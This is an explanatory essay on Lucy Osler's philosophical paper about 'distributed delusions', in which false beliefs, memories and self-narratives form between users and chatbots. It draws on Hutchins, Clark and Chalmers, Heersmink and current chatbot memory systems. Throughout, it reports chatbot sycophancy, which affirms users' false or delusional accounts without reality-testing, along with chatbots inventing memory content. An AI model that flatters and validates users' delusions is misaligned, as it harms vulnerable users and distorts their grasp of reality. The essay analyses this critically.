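# Distributed cognition in the Exeter study "Hallucinating with AI"

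## What the Exeter study claims and the theory behind it

Distributed cognition is the theory that processes such as remembering and reasoning can take place across people, tools and surroundings, not only inside one person's head. Its standard examples are ships' crews, notebooks and married couples. In *Hallucinating with AI* (2025), Lucy Osler, a philosopher at the University of Exeter, applies this theory to chatbots. She argues that people who rely on a chatbot to remember, plan or talk through their lives can come to hold false beliefs that form in conversation with it and depend on both the person and the chatbot. She calls these distributed delusions. The term also covers false memories and false self-narratives, the stories people tell about who they are and what has happened to them.

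Osler starts with the common phrase "AI hallucination", which usually means a false statement from a chatbot, such as an invented court case or the advice to put glue on pizza. On this view, the chatbot produces an error and a person may or may not accept it. Osler describes this as AI hallucinating *at* us, and she thinks it leaves out the ways people hallucinate *with* AI. Sometimes a person has come to remember or plan partly through the chatbot, and the chatbot introduces an error into that process. At other times the error starts with the person, and the chatbot affirms it, adds detail and helps keep it going.

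Osler finds the errors that start with the user more interesting, because in those cases the chatbot has two functions at once. It is a cognitive artefact, an object that people use to help them think, like a map or a calendar. It is also what she calls a quasi-Other, something that users experience as like another person, whether or not they believe it is one. A false belief written in a notebook gets no response, but a chatbot replies, and Osler argues that the reply can feel like confirmation from someone else.

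### The paper and its two versions

Osler posted a preprint in August 2025 with the subtitle "AI Psychosis as Distributed Delusions". The journal *Philosophy & Technology* published the paper on 11 February 2026, according to Live Science's *AI hallucinations work both ways, study shows*, and by then the subtitle had become "Distributed Delusions and 'AI Psychosis'". "AI psychosis" is a popular label for cases in which people develop delusions, or their existing delusions worsen, over long conversations with chatbots. The new subtitle no longer equates AI psychosis with distributed delusions, and it puts the label in quotation marks.

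The abstract changed in the same direction. In the preprint, "AI psychosis" is the popular name for examples of what Osler describes, but the journal abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *When AI Becomes a Co-Author of Your Delusions*, applies the name only to "extreme examples". In the preprint, users and chatbots jointly construct "our beliefs, narratives, and our realities", where the journal version has "our sense of reality", a claim about experience that is easier to defend. The preprint abstract ends by calling generative AI a seductive case of distributed cognition, and the journal abstract replaces "cognition" with "delusion".

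These are changes of emphasis. Both abstracts include the two sources of error, the chatbot's dual function and the appeal to distributed cognition, and ScienceBlog's account of the journal version, *When Chatbots Join the Delusion*, covers the same main examples as the preprint. One addition that does bear on the argument is an example reported by Live Science. Osler now cites the release of ChatGPT-5 in August 2025, when OpenAI made its chatbot less agreeable, then promised to make it "warmer and friendlier" after users complained. In the preprint she had already doubted that companies would discourage intimate conversations, since these build the trust that brings users back, and the ChatGPT-5 episode gave her an actual case of commercial pressure working against a fix.

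"Hallucinating with AI" is a philosophical argument, without participants or data of its own. The University of Exeter's press release, *Generative AI does not just hallucinate at us*, calls it a study and says that Osler "analysed real cases", which could suggest clinical research. Osler takes an existing theory and asks what follows if chatbots are among the tools it covers. Some of her examples are invented, such as the user who asks a chatbot how to recover a fortune his mother hid in a Swiss vault. Others come from court records and the press. The main one is Jaswant Singh Chail, who entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021 after weeks of conversation with a chatbot companion.

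This kind of argument can show that a concept is coherent and describes a case better than rival concepts, but it cannot establish how common distributed delusions are or what Chail would have done without the chatbot. Osler acknowledges that she is speculating when she suggests that the chatbot's affirmation helped turn his beliefs into action.

### Delusion, hallucination and sycophancy

In psychiatry, a delusion is a disorder of belief. The DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". A hallucination is a disorder of perception, such as hearing a voice that nobody else can hear. Psychosis is the wider condition in which a person loses contact with reality, typically with delusions, hallucinations or both.

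These definitions are not settled. In *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026), the Copenhagen researcher Kasper Møller Nielsen and Osler point out that any of the usual marks of a delusion (certainty, resistance to correction, impossible content) can be absent from a real one. The same marks also fit some religious convictions, superstitions and conspiracy theories. The DSM-5 does not define psychosis.

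Osler deliberately uses "delusion" and "hallucination" more broadly than a clinician would. She counts as delusions not only the clinical kind but also beliefs, memories and self-narratives that lack grounding in reality "to greater or lesser extent". She uses "hallucination" as an umbrella term for thinking and perceiving that go wrong between a person and an AI system, and gives two reasons for doing so. The first is that thought and perception are hard to separate in practice. If someone hears knocking that is not there and asks a chatbot what to do about it, a reply that takes the knocking for granted may make the sound seem more real. The second is that the word is already established in public discussion of AI. She says readers who dislike this usage can take the paper as a case for distributed delusions only and treat "hallucination" as a provocation.

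Osler's choice of word also places her in an older dispute over whether to call a chatbot's errors hallucinations. Several philosophers object to the term, arguing that a language model perceives nothing and so cannot misperceive. Some prefer "bullshit", which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used for speech produced without regard to whether it is true. Osler takes no side, because she is not describing hallucinations that belong to the machine. In an interview for Nautilus' *Why You’re More Likely to Develop AI-Psychosis than to Join a Cult*, she agreed that the word is unhelpful for factual errors and restated her own claim, which she means literally, that "hallucinations can arise out of a human-AI interaction".

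However, the broad usage covers both mild and severe cases. Suppose a chatbot invents a museum and a man comes to "remember" it as one of his favourites. He would probably stop believing in it if he looked for the museum and couldn't find it, so the belief lacks the fixity central to the clinical definition of delusion. In Osler's vocabulary he still has a distributed delusion, and so does a man with diagnosed psychosis who believes he is an assassin. We can therefore learn little about severe cases from evidence about mild ones. Nielsen and Osler, writing three months after the journal version appeared, themselves call it superficial to treat delusions simply as false beliefs. In their view, psychosis changes a person's whole sense of sharing a world with others.

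Sycophancy, the argument's other key term, is a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user. Nielsen and Osler trace it to design and training. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developers adjust the model towards the answers that scored well. Nielsen and Osler write that the resulting chatbot tends to align itself with whatever view the user has expressed. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, define sycophancy more tightly as "validating without reality-testing", where reality-testing means checking whether something exists outside one's own mind. For Osler, sycophancy explains why the chatbot's social side is risky. The user gets the agreement another person might give, but not the doubts that person might also raise.

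### The navigation team as a thinking system

The theory that Osler draws on owes much to a study of ship navigation. In November 1980 Edwin Hutchins was aboard a US Navy ship to study the people who ran its steam engines. In *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins (1995) recalls that the navigation team's work caught his attention when he went up to the bridge for the last hours of the voyage. He began a full study in 1984, as a civilian psychologist at a Navy research centre. He first meant to examine how individuals think in natural settings, and saw how much the thinking depended on the group only after his first period of study at sea.

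Near land, a crew can find its position by taking the bearings of landmarks, recording them and drawing the corresponding lines on a chart. The ship lies where the lines cross. On a large vessel several people share this work, and each may handle only one step. A bearing is read from an instrument, spoken as a number, written down and then drawn as a line on the chart. Hutchins calls this the propagation of representational state across media. The same information moves from one form to another, and each conversion is part of the calculation. To explain how the crew found the position, one would have to follow the information through all these forms, because one sailor's knowledge would account for only part of the process.

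For this reason Hutchins took the whole team with its instruments as his unit of analysis. He argues that groups have cognitive properties that nobody could predict from the properties of their members, and that a person working with a tool has very different abilities from the same person without it. One such group property is resilience. In his account of bearing-taking, summarised in AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, the members' knowledge overlaps, so the system can survive the failure of an individual part.

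Hutchins warns that groups do not always think better than individuals, and he found in computer simulations of communicating networks that more communication does not always help. His theory does not guarantee that a distributed process reaches the right answer, so Osler can apply it to error.

Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh (2000) later set out the approach in general terms in *Distributed cognition*, which states two principles. First, researchers should draw the boundary of a cognitive process according to how its elements work together, wherever those elements are located. Second, they should expect a wider range of mechanisms than the handling of symbols inside one person. Their example from aviation is the round airspeed dial. Pilots rarely think of their speed as a number and instead use the dial's layout to compare their actual and desired speeds. When manufacturers replaced the dial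 with a digital tape display, they inadvertently removed the features that pilots had been using, a loss that an account limited to the pilot's mind would have missed.

Hollan and colleagues describe distributed cognition as "a perspective on all of cognition, rather than a particular kind of cognition", which affects how one should read Osler. Researchers in this tradition draw the boundary of a cognitive system where it best explains what they are studying, rather than sorting thoughts into distributed and undistributed ones. Hollan and colleagues accept that the traditional boundary around one individual is sometimes exactly right.

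### Otto's notebook and the argument from equal function

Philosophers have defended a bolder claim, the extended mind thesis, which holds that an outside object can literally be part of someone's mind. In *The Extended Mind*, Andy Clark and David Chalmers (1998) approach it through the computer game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes to fit them into gaps. Turning a shape by 90 degrees on the screen takes about 100 milliseconds, plus about 200 to select the button, while turning it in the imagination takes about 1,000. Players often turn the shape on the screen to find out whether it will fit, which replaces some of the imagining they would otherwise have to do.

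Clark and Chalmers also imagine a future player with a brain implant that turns the shapes as quickly as the button does. They ask why the button's work shouldn't count as thinking if the implant's does. Pointing out that the button is outside the skull doesn't answer them, because whether thinking can happen outside the skull is the point in dispute. They conclude that when something in the world does a job that we would call cognitive if it happened in the head, it is part of the cognitive process. Philosophers now call this the parity principle.

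Clark and Chalmers extend their argument from cognitive processes to beliefs with the example of Otto and Inga. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Most people would agree that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it, since the information was stored in her memory. According to Clark and Chalmers, stored information is a belief because of the role it plays in being available when needed and combining with desires to guide action. Otto's notebook entry plays the same role, so they conclude that he also believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up, and that part of his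 belief was in the notebook.

A sceptic can reply that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, and learns where the museum is when he reads it. Clark and Chalmers answer that this adds a step to every explanation of what Otto does, and that the step is as pointless as explaining Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory. They answer the objection that Otto could lose the notebook by saying that sleep and drink also interrupt Inga's memory.

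Clark and Chalmers do not extend the conclusion to every source of information. Four features make Otto's case clear. The notebook is a constant in his life, he can consult it easily, he automatically accepts what he finds in it, and he consciously accepted each entry at some time in the past. Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether the last feature is necessary. This question matters more with a chatbot, which composes new sentences as well as returning old information. The case for calling the information a belief is weaker when these features are present to a lesser degree. In 1998 Clark and Chalmers thought that the internet would lack several of them for most people.

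A variant of the story comes close to Osler's subject. Twin Otto is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards, but some time ago he wrote 51st Street in his notebook by mistake. Clark and Chalmers say that he believes the museum is on 51st Street, and he walks to the wrong place. They use him to show that two people with identical brains can differ in what they believe. If their thesis holds, his false belief also lies partly in an object, so errors can extend beyond the head just as knowledge can. But Twin Otto made the mistake himself, and the notebook did nothing to elaborate or defend it.

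### Complementary tools and remembering together

The argument from equal function, or parity, suits notebooks because a written address does much the same job as a remembered one, but many useful tools don't do a job the brain already does. The philosopher Michael Wheeler says the early literature on extended cognition concentrated almost entirely on parity. Later writers, including Richard Menary and John Sutton, emphasized complementarity, the idea that a tool can be part of a thought process because it does something the brain does badly or cannot do. In a passage reproduced on P2P Foundation's *Extended Mind Hypothesis*, Sutton presents the two as distinct but compatible movements.

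Osler illustrates complementarity with Evelyn Tribble's work on the actors of the Globe Theatre in London, who had to keep an enormous number of parts ready for performance. They managed it with the help of the stage space, props, outline diagrams of the plot and the positions of their own bodies. Sutton says that such aids "are nothing like" the inner workings of memory. This difference makes them valuable, because it lets the actors do what would have been nearly impossible unaided. The actor and the theatre produce the remembering together, and it would be a different process without the theatre.

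Complementarity fits chatbots better than parity does. Under parity, one would ask whether a chatbot stores and returns information as memory does, which would largely leave out the qualities that worry Osler. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, a 2026 review, makes this point by drawing on Osler's paper. It says that AI, unlike a notebook, offers things the brain lacks, such as unlimited patience and an immediate, flattering arrangement of the user's story. The question is then what a person can come to believe with a chatbot that they would not have worked out, or kept believing, alone.

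Other people can complement memory too. Psychologists use the term transactive memory for remembering that depends on two or more people together. The standard example is a long-married couple recalling an event in conversation. One supplies the name of the hotel, this prompts the other to mention the weather, and they end up with an account that neither could have given alone. Clark and Chalmers had allowed for something similar, citing a newspaper report on the basketball coach John Wooden, whose wife Nell recognised people for him at tournaments because he rarely remembered names. Nell Wooden worked rather like Otto's notebook, as a store her husband could consult. When the couple reminisce, by contrast, both contribute and both come away with a changed memory.

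Drawing on the philosopher Regina Fabry, Osler extends the idea from memories to self-narratives. When someone tells a friend about a quarrel, the friend's questions draw attention to some parts and away from others, and a raised eyebrow may change how the speaker judges their own conduct. In this process, called co-construction, both parties help shape a belief, memory or self-narrative.

People who remember together add detail to each other's accounts and confirm that things happened as described. This confirmation provides what Osler calls intersubjective validation, the sense that something is real because someone else confirms it. It often makes the memory more accurate, since each partner can correct the other. But if both partners have the same false memory, each one's agreement makes the other more confident in it, and a partner who is gaslighting the other can use that person's trust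 to distort what they remember. Osler's distributed delusion is the same type of failure, with a chatbot in place of the partner.

The comparison holds only up to a point. A husband who confirms his wife's memory of a holiday was there too, so his agreement is a second witness's evidence. On private matters, a chatbot has only the user's own account and whatever its training text makes plausible, so its agreement adds little or no independent evidence, however much it may feel like corroboration. Osler builds on this difference. She writes that generative AI often takes the user's interpretation of reality as the ground of the conversation, and she told Nautilus that other people have their own connection to the world even when they reinforce a distorted belief.

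### Distribution as a matter of degree

Osler takes from these strands the view that distribution comes in degrees. Like Sutton, Kim Sterelny, Richard Heersmink and others, she sees no sharp line between thinking that involves the world and thinking that does not. A process is more distributed the more closely the person and the tool work as one system. Heersmink judges this closeness on several dimensions, including trust, accessibility and personalisation. Otto's notebook scores high on these, while a metro map that a tourist uses for a few days scores lower.

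Osler is more guarded about the extended mind thesis. Some theorists, such as Sterelny, treat cases like Otto's as the far end of the same scale. In a footnote to the preprint, Osler says she will "remain neutral on this point" and commits only to the view that thinking and feeling can be more or less distributed across a person's surroundings.

She therefore makes no blanket claim about chatbots and their users. Whether a given delusion is distributed, and how far, depends on how the person uses the system. Someone who asks a chatbot once whether 3,821 is a prime number and gets the wrong answer has received little more than bad information, but the case for a distributed delusion is stronger when someone has talked through every plan with the same chatbot for months. The view also does not require the chatbot to believe anything, perceive anything or be conscious, just as it does not require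 this of Otto's notebook.

Accuracy is not one of the dimensions of integration. Trust, easy access and personal tailoring integrate a tool into a person's thinking whether the tool's contents are true or false. On this account, the features that make a chatbot a good memory aid would also build its errors more deeply into the user's thinking.

Osler is neutral about the extended mind, but she can't avoid every dispute about where thinking happens. She calls AI systems potential "co-constituents" of our cognitive processes and insists that hallucinating with AI is more than a metaphor. Both statements go further than the widely accepted claim that chatbots affect what people believe. They imply that an AI system can be part of a thought process (constitution) rather than only affect it from outside (causal influence). A scale of integration measures how tightly two things work together, and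 it is not obvious that any degree of integration makes an outside influence part of the process.

The older tradition offers her a more modest reading. Hollan and colleagues hold that distributed cognition is a perspective on all cognition. On this view, calling a delusion distributed proposes a unit of study, which is both sides of the conversation over time, because the user's beliefs alone will not explain how the delusion grew. Hutchins himself has moved further in this direction, proposing in *The cultural ecosystem of human cognition* (2013) a shift from local examples of extended mind to the wider cultural systems in which people think. A unit of study should be judged by what it helps explain, and clinicians could find this one useful without deciding whether any part of a patient's belief is located in a chatbot.

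Osler's wording mostly supports the stronger reading, but not all of her argument depends on it. In her conclusion, she says readers who reject distributed cognition can still accept much of what she says. They can agree that a chatbot that produces and affirms errors over a long period can affect people's sense of who they are and their grasp of what is real. For those readers, the chatbot influences the delusion, possibly powerfully, but the delusion remains the user's own.

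## Memory shared with a chatbot: the study's thought experiments

The first kind of distributed delusion Osler describes begins with a chatbot's error. To show how such an error could enter someone's memory, she invents LLM-Otto, a version of Otto who relies on a chatbot instead of a notebook to recall his favourite places in New York. (LLM stands for large language model, the type of system behind chatbots.) She uses the philosopher Richard Heersmink's scale to judge how closely LLM-Otto and the chatbot are integrated.

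### The eight dimensions of integration

Heersmink (2014) built the scale in *Dimensions of integration in embedded and extended cognitive systems* from earlier proposals by Sutton, Sterelny, Menary and others. Each dimension describes a relation between a person and a tool, so the same map can score differently for different readers. Osler quotes the list as worded in Heersmink's later paper, *Extended mind and cognitive enhancement* (2015).

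Information flow is the direction in which information moves. It moves one way from a road sign to its reader, who cannot change the sign. A shopping list involves two-way flow, because the shopper writes it and later reads it. In reciprocal flow, each step depends on the one before. For example, someone drafting an essay writes an outline, thinks of a detail while reading it, and changes the outline as a result. Heersmink considers reciprocal flow a much closer form of integration than the other two.

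Accessibility, which Heersmink at first called reliability, is whether people can get at the information when they need it. He imagines a compass that works perfectly but is useless to a hiker because it weighs fifty kilograms. A paper diary can be read without a battery, and an online calendar is still available if the phone is lost. How much a person needs the tool also matters, and someone with a poor memory will depend on a diary more than most people do. Durability is how long the relationship between person and tool lasts, which can range from a shopping list used once to a ruler that a carpenter may use for years.

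Trust is the person's attitude to whether the information is true. People sometimes judge this consciously, but they often accept information without thinking because they wrote it themselves or because many others rely on it, as with a train timetable. Heersmink describes an Australian television advertisement in which a parent shops from a list on a smartphone while a child at home adds items to it from the family computer. The parent trusts the list because they wrote it, but that is a weaker reason on a networked phone than it was on paper.

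Transparency in use means the person can operate the tool with little conscious attention. Ease of interpretation concerns the tool's content. Almost anyone can understand a photograph, but reading a brain scan takes training. Personalisation ranges from interchangeable objects such as newspapers, through a textbook full of the reader's own notes, to what Sterelny calls entrenchment, in which the person's habits have also adapted to the tool. Cognitive transformation covers the changes that come with use. A newcomer who uses a city map for long enough learns part of the layout by heart and may no longer need the map. Heersmink also includes changes in the tool, such as the changing contents of a phone.

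These dimensions affect one another. Frequent use tends to lead to personalisation, which encourages trust. Heersmink declines to rank them, and he does not offer them as necessary and sufficient conditions for a tool to be part of someone's mind. The later paper adds only a rule of thumb that a densely integrated tool can generally count as part of an extended cognitive system. Whether a tool is "highly integrated" is therefore an overall judgement, and two people could disagree about it given the same facts.

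### Notebook, metro map and chatbot compared

Osler classes LLM-Otto's chatbot as a highly integrated tool, like the notebook and unlike the metro map, but she does not assess each example on all eight dimensions. In the table, a dagger (†) marks ratings drawn from Osler's descriptions and a double dagger (‡) marks those drawn from Heersmink's. Unmarked ratings are inferences from Heersmink's definitions and the details of each example.

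| Dimension | Otto's notebook | Visitor's metro map | LLM-Otto's chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information flow | Two-way: he writes entries and reads them back‡ | One-way: the visitor only reads it‡ | Reciprocal: replies build on earlier exchanges |
| Accessibility | High: he carries it everywhere† | Moderate: easy to carry, but covers one network | High: he can consult it easily† |
| Durability | High: he uses it all the time† | Low: a few days† | High: he uses it regularly† |
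| Trust | High: he relies on it† | High: many people rely on the same map‡ | High: he has come to trust it† |
| Transparency in use | High: he consults it almost automatically† | Low at first: a visitor has to study it | High: regular use has made it so† |
| Ease of interpretation | High: he wrote it himself‡ | Moderate: the symbols take some learning | High: it replies in ordinary language |
| Personalisation | High† | None: every traveller gets the same map | High: it tailors answers to his past conversations† |
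| Cognitive transformation | High: his routines have formed around it‡ | Slight: he learns a little of the layout | Unclear: the chatbot's records change, but his own habits may not have |

The metro map rates as well as the other two on trust, and its overall rating is low mainly because it is used briefly and is not personalised. The philosopher Robert Clowes (2020) gives a similar example in *The Internet Extended Person*. A forgetful commuter might rely on the London Tube map in a way that met all of Clark and Chalmers's conditions. Yet many people would hesitate to call the map part of her mind, because millions of travellers use it in much the same way and she has contributed nothing to it.

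Osler says little about transformation, the last row. She writes that the chatbot allows Otto to remember in a way he could not do alone, but this is dependence, which Heersmink discusses under accessibility. Transformation would require some lasting change in Otto's abilities or routines, and Osler does not say whether the chatbot causes one.

The chatbot scores higher than the notebook on information flow, and that flow also introduces the error. If nobody else writes in Otto's notebook, it contains only what he wrote, including any mistakes, whereas a chatbot can produce an entry he never made.

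Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025), in *Generative Midtended Cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that such scales were designed with passive tools in mind. When a tool only responds to its user, effortless use is a good sign that the user is in control. They contrast this with a smart tennis racket, which makes play feel seamless even though it adjusts the player's movements in ways the player does not fully notice. If they are right, LLM-Otto's high transparency score could mean either that the chatbot supports his memory smoothly or that he has stopped noticing what it adds.

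### How the invented museum becomes a memory

In Osler's story, Otto has often talked to the chatbot about New York, and it can draw on those conversations to remind him of the places he likes. One day its list also includes the "Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art", which does not exist. Otto has come to treat these lists as his own recollections, so he accepts the item and sets off around Manhattan to find a place he "remembers".

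So far Otto wrongly believes that the museum exists and that it is one of his favourites. These are errors in semantic memory, which is memory for facts. Osler suggests that they could spread to episodic memory, which is memory for events in one's own life, if the chatbot showed Otto a photo of the museum, perhaps a generated one with him in it. He might then seem to recall the visit itself, with sights and other sensory detail. Only experiments can show whether generated photos affect people in this way.

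Osler agrees that the chatbot introduced the error, but she attributes the hallucination to "the distributed cognitive process that spans the human-AI interaction". She argues that when the list is correct, Otto remembers his favourite places through the chatbot, and the list is part of his remembering. The false list comes from the same process and does the same job, so it should be part of his misremembering. Anyone who thinks Otto was only ever looking things up can reject the claim that the correct list is part of his remembering, and then the conclusion about misremembering does not follow.

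A tourist who read the same list might come to believe that Manhattan has a Yankee Museum, but she would not misremember her own past, because she does not use the chatbot to recall it. The false memory therefore depends on Otto's habits as well as the chatbot's output, which is a good reason to study the two together. This does not mean Otto shares the blame, because he did the same thing on the day of the error as on every other day.

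Clark and Chalmers's fourth condition is that Otto consciously accepted the information in the past, but he had not accepted any information about the museum before the chatbot listed it. If past acceptance is necessary, the museum was not among his extended beliefs when he asked for the list, and the list misled him when he read it, much as a false guidebook might. Osler can avoid this difficulty because she takes no position on extended beliefs. She only needs to claim that the activity of recalling is spread over Otto and the chatbot.

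Otto is imaginary, and Osler stipulates that he trusts the chatbot and uses it regularly. The example shows that a chatbot can be closely integrated into a person's remembering and still supply false content, so anyone who accepts distributed remembering should also accept distributed misremembering. But it is not evidence that real users treat a chatbot's answers as their own memories, or that chatbots often invent favourite places.

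### Cloud-Otto and the replaced list

Osler adapted LLM-Otto from an earlier character, Clowes's Cloud-Otto, who stores his memories in smartphone apps. One app, WeGo, holds a list of ten places that he chose himself, with his star ratings and the date of his last visit to each. Every day except Sunday, when he goes to church, the app directs him to the place at the top of the list. If he visits the Museum of Modern Art today, it drops to the bottom, and he does not return until he has visited the other nine places.

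The company then "upgrades" the service and emails Cloud-Otto the new terms, but he is busy at the Empire State Building and does not read them in detail. Unless he opts out or pays, the app now picks the attraction that visitors rated highest in the past week. So far that has always been the Empire State Building, so Cloud-Otto goes there day after day without realising that the list is no longer his.

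Clowes points out that Cloud-Otto and WeGo would score highly on Heersmink's dimensions even after the change. He still thinks it odd to count the app as part of Cloud-Otto, who can neither control it nor notice that it has stopped serving his purposes. He argues that WeGo lacks reflective transparency, the extent to which a system lets users see and influence how it produces its results. This can conflict with transparency in use, because people who operate a tool without thinking about it are less likely to notice a change in how it works. Clowes allows that WeGo might still be called part of Cloud-Otto's mind, but says it would then be hard to see Cloud-Otto as a coherent agent.

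Osler concludes from LLM-Otto's close integration with the chatbot that its errors become errors in his remembering, whereas Clowes concludes from a similar case that close integration is not enough to make a system part of a person. The two claims are compatible, since a process of remembering could include a tool that is not part of the person. But Clowes's objection makes the table's high ratings less reassuring, because none of the eight dimensions covers whether the user can find out how the tool arrived at its answer.

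The errors also differ. The Empire State Building exists and visitors do rate it highly, so WeGo's recommendation is false only as a record of what Cloud-Otto likes. It comes from a business decision that he could have learned about from an email. Nobody decided to add the Yankee Museum to LLM-Otto's list, and no email explains it. Osler also considers a version closer to Clowes's, in which the company puts past conversations behind a paywall and the chatbot lists generic attractions instead. In that case, she says, the tool is changing Otto's memory rather than supporting it.

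### How chatbot memory works in late 2026

Osler's preprint appeared a few months after ChatGPT began drawing on past conversations in general. OpenAI has since rebuilt the feature, and its June 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, gives the history. From April 2024 ChatGPT kept "saved memories", short notes made during a conversation, usually after a clear cue such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. These notes tended to go out of date. In April 2025 the company added a background process called dreaming, which goes through a user's chat history and compiles useful information without being asked. The 2026 system builds on this process and revises the stored information over time.

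According to OpenAI's help article *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on saved memories, past chats, the user's standing instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail. It selects what seems relevant rather than keeping every detail or searching the full history for each reply.

Users can read a summary of what the system has stored, correct it, or turn memory off. They can also open a temporary chat, which does not create or update memories. A "Sources" list may appear under a reply and show, for example, which past chat or email contributed to it. OpenAI cautions that the summary is incomplete and that the list may not show everything that shaped the reply. Deleting information can take several steps, because a saved memory may remain after the user deletes the chat it came from.

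Anthropic's chatbot Claude works similarly. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that users can ask Claude to search their earlier conversations, and that it can carry information into new ones. Memory is on by default for individual users, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* (August 2026). Users who allow Claude to store sensitive topics see a notice each time it does so, and its memory always excludes some information, such as government identity numbers and immigration status. The programmer Simon Willison, describing an early version of the search function, noted that users could see exactly when Claude consulted their past chats. In Clowes's terms, this gives Claude's memory some reflective transparency.

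Retrieval still fails at times. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's own test results, in which factual recall rose from 67.9 per cent in 2025 to 82.8 per cent in 2026, leaving about one failure in six. A failure could be an omission or a generic answer as well as an invention, so the figure does not measure how often ChatGPT makes up a memory.

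### How this differs from Otto's notes

Of these features, saved memories are the most like Otto's notebook. Another help page, OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, advises people to use them for anything they always want ChatGPT to take into account. Information drawn from past chats is less stable, because the system can revise it without the user doing anything. Otto's notebook contains only what he wrote down, but a chatbot writes a new reply each time and may produce a plausible museum name even with nothing relevant stored.

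Heersmink contrasts memories in the brain, which blend with one another and change as new information arrives, with external records, which usually stay as they were written. Chatbot memory is external, but it changes and combines information from different times. It is therefore more like human memory than a notebook is, and less useful than a notebook for checking what a person remembers.

OpenAI illustrates memory updating with a stored note that changes from "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. This is useful if the trip took place, but if the user cancelled it without telling the chatbot, an update based only on the date would record a visit that never happened. The chatbot could make this error without inventing a place, and the error would concern an event in the user's own life, as in Osler's photo example.

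Real users have also had something like Cloud-Otto's experience. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one person called the replacement "really disruptive" because they had used saved memories to configure how ChatGPT worked. This is a single complaint, and OpenAI lets some users switch back to the older system. When Anthropic moved its users to a new version of memory, those who thought Claude had forgotten something could export their old memory until 9 September 2026. As with the WeGo email, this helped only users who noticed the offer in time.

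LLM-Otto is still plausible, but a chatbot is now less likely to invent a museum. The sample replies in OpenAI's announcement cite current information from websites, and a chatbot that looks places up this way is more likely to detect that a museum does not exist. Today it is more likely to err by naming a real museum that Otto has never visited or did not enjoy. A web search would confirm that the museum exists and give its opening hours, but would not normally show what Otto thought of it.

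He can now check the answer in ways that Osler's story does not include. He could open the list of sources and look for a conversation in which he mentioned the museum. But he would first have to doubt the answer, and he has grown used to accepting such answers without question. If he has Alzheimer's disease, like the original Otto, he might read the whole memory summary and still not know which entry was wrong.

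## Beliefs and self-narratives built in conversation

In the LLM-Otto example, the chatbot made the mistake about the museum, and that one wrong answer was enough to send Otto across Manhattan. In the second kind of distributed delusion, the user supplies the false idea, and the chatbot affirms it and adds to it over many exchanges. The user makes a claim, the chatbot accepts it and supplies a detail, and the user takes that detail for granted in the next message. Osler includes ideas that are not yet full delusions but may become so during the conversation.

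A chatbot's statements might each be accurate and still assume something false. If a man wrongly believes that his neighbours are spying on him and asks how to block a hidden camera, the chatbot could give accurate advice while treating the spying as real.

### How a listener shapes a self-narrative

Osler models this process on ordinary conversation, and in particular on Regina Fabry's account of self-narration. Fabry (2025), in *Narrative gaslighting*, describes self-narration as arranging and rearranging past experiences and expected futures into a story. Fabry argues that people often form the story while telling it, under the influence of whoever is listening. A listener may ask questions, show approval or disapproval, or offer an interpretation, as therapists do when they suggest a connection between two periods of a patient's life.

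In an earlier paper, *Narrative Railroading* (2024), Osler breaks storytelling into steps at which such influence can enter. The steps come from the philosopher Peter Goldie, who says people make a narrative by selecting material, connecting it, and giving it emotional and evaluative colour. Osler might say she worked from home one morning because it was raining and she wanted coffee and comfortable clothes. Her mother might say she was anxious about overdue work and used the rain as an excuse. The two accounts agree about the rain and the coffee but give very different pictures of Osler.

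Her example of outside influence is a family that likes to reminisce about one child's tantrums. The relatives never mention the child's kindness, they connect the tantrums with a parent's anxiety, and they make the grown-up child feel ashamed. Each of these makes the person more likely to settle on the story of having been a "problem child", even if every tantrum happened.

A chatbot can contribute to all three steps, since it can ask about one event, link it to another and call someone's behaviour unfair. But a chatbot that communicates only in text has no face to show the involuntary unease that a friend might, so it can express doubt only in words.

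Fabry also warns against assuming that listeners help. In what she calls narrative gaslighting, a listener maliciously undermines someone's confidence in their ability to remember events, interpret them or find the right concept for them, until the person doubts their own story. The chatbot users Osler discusses have nearly the opposite problem, because the chatbot's agreement makes them more confident in a story they ought to doubt.

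### Narrative railroading

Osler's own concept of narrative railroading covers both problems. Video game players say that a game "railroads" them when it forces them down a fixed storyline. Narrative railroading similarly narrows someone's options for telling their own story. It comes in degrees and can be unintentional. The relatives who bring up the tantrums, for example, may simply find them funny. People can also resist it, especially if they distrust the source or already have a different view of themselves. Gaslighting is one form of railroading, but other forms leave people more confident in the resulting story.

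Osler developed the idea mainly for software that influences how people remember their past. Apple Photos, for example, combines family Christmas pictures from different years into a montage with sentimental music, which suggests that the gatherings were always warm. The arguments are missing, perhaps because the algorithm left them out or because nobody photographed them. An album of smiling pictures from a past relationship might lead someone to regret a break-up that was for the best. Fitness trackers record what is easy to count and then add a judgement, such as treating 10,000 steps a day as a sign of good health.

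These examples qualify Heersmink's view that external records let people remember their past more reliably and in more detail. The Christmas montage may be reliable in the sense that every photograph is genuine, but the story it suggests is still misleading.

A chatbot's user selects much of the information that shapes its replies. Osler imagines someone who describes a break-up in a way that casts them as the wronged partner. Through careful prompting and selective disclosure, this person can unintentionally train the chatbot to affirm and develop their preferred version. The user limits the information available to the chatbot, and its sympathetic replies in turn make other interpretations less likely to occur to the user. If the chatbot stores the account in its memory, the next conversation could start from the one-sided version.

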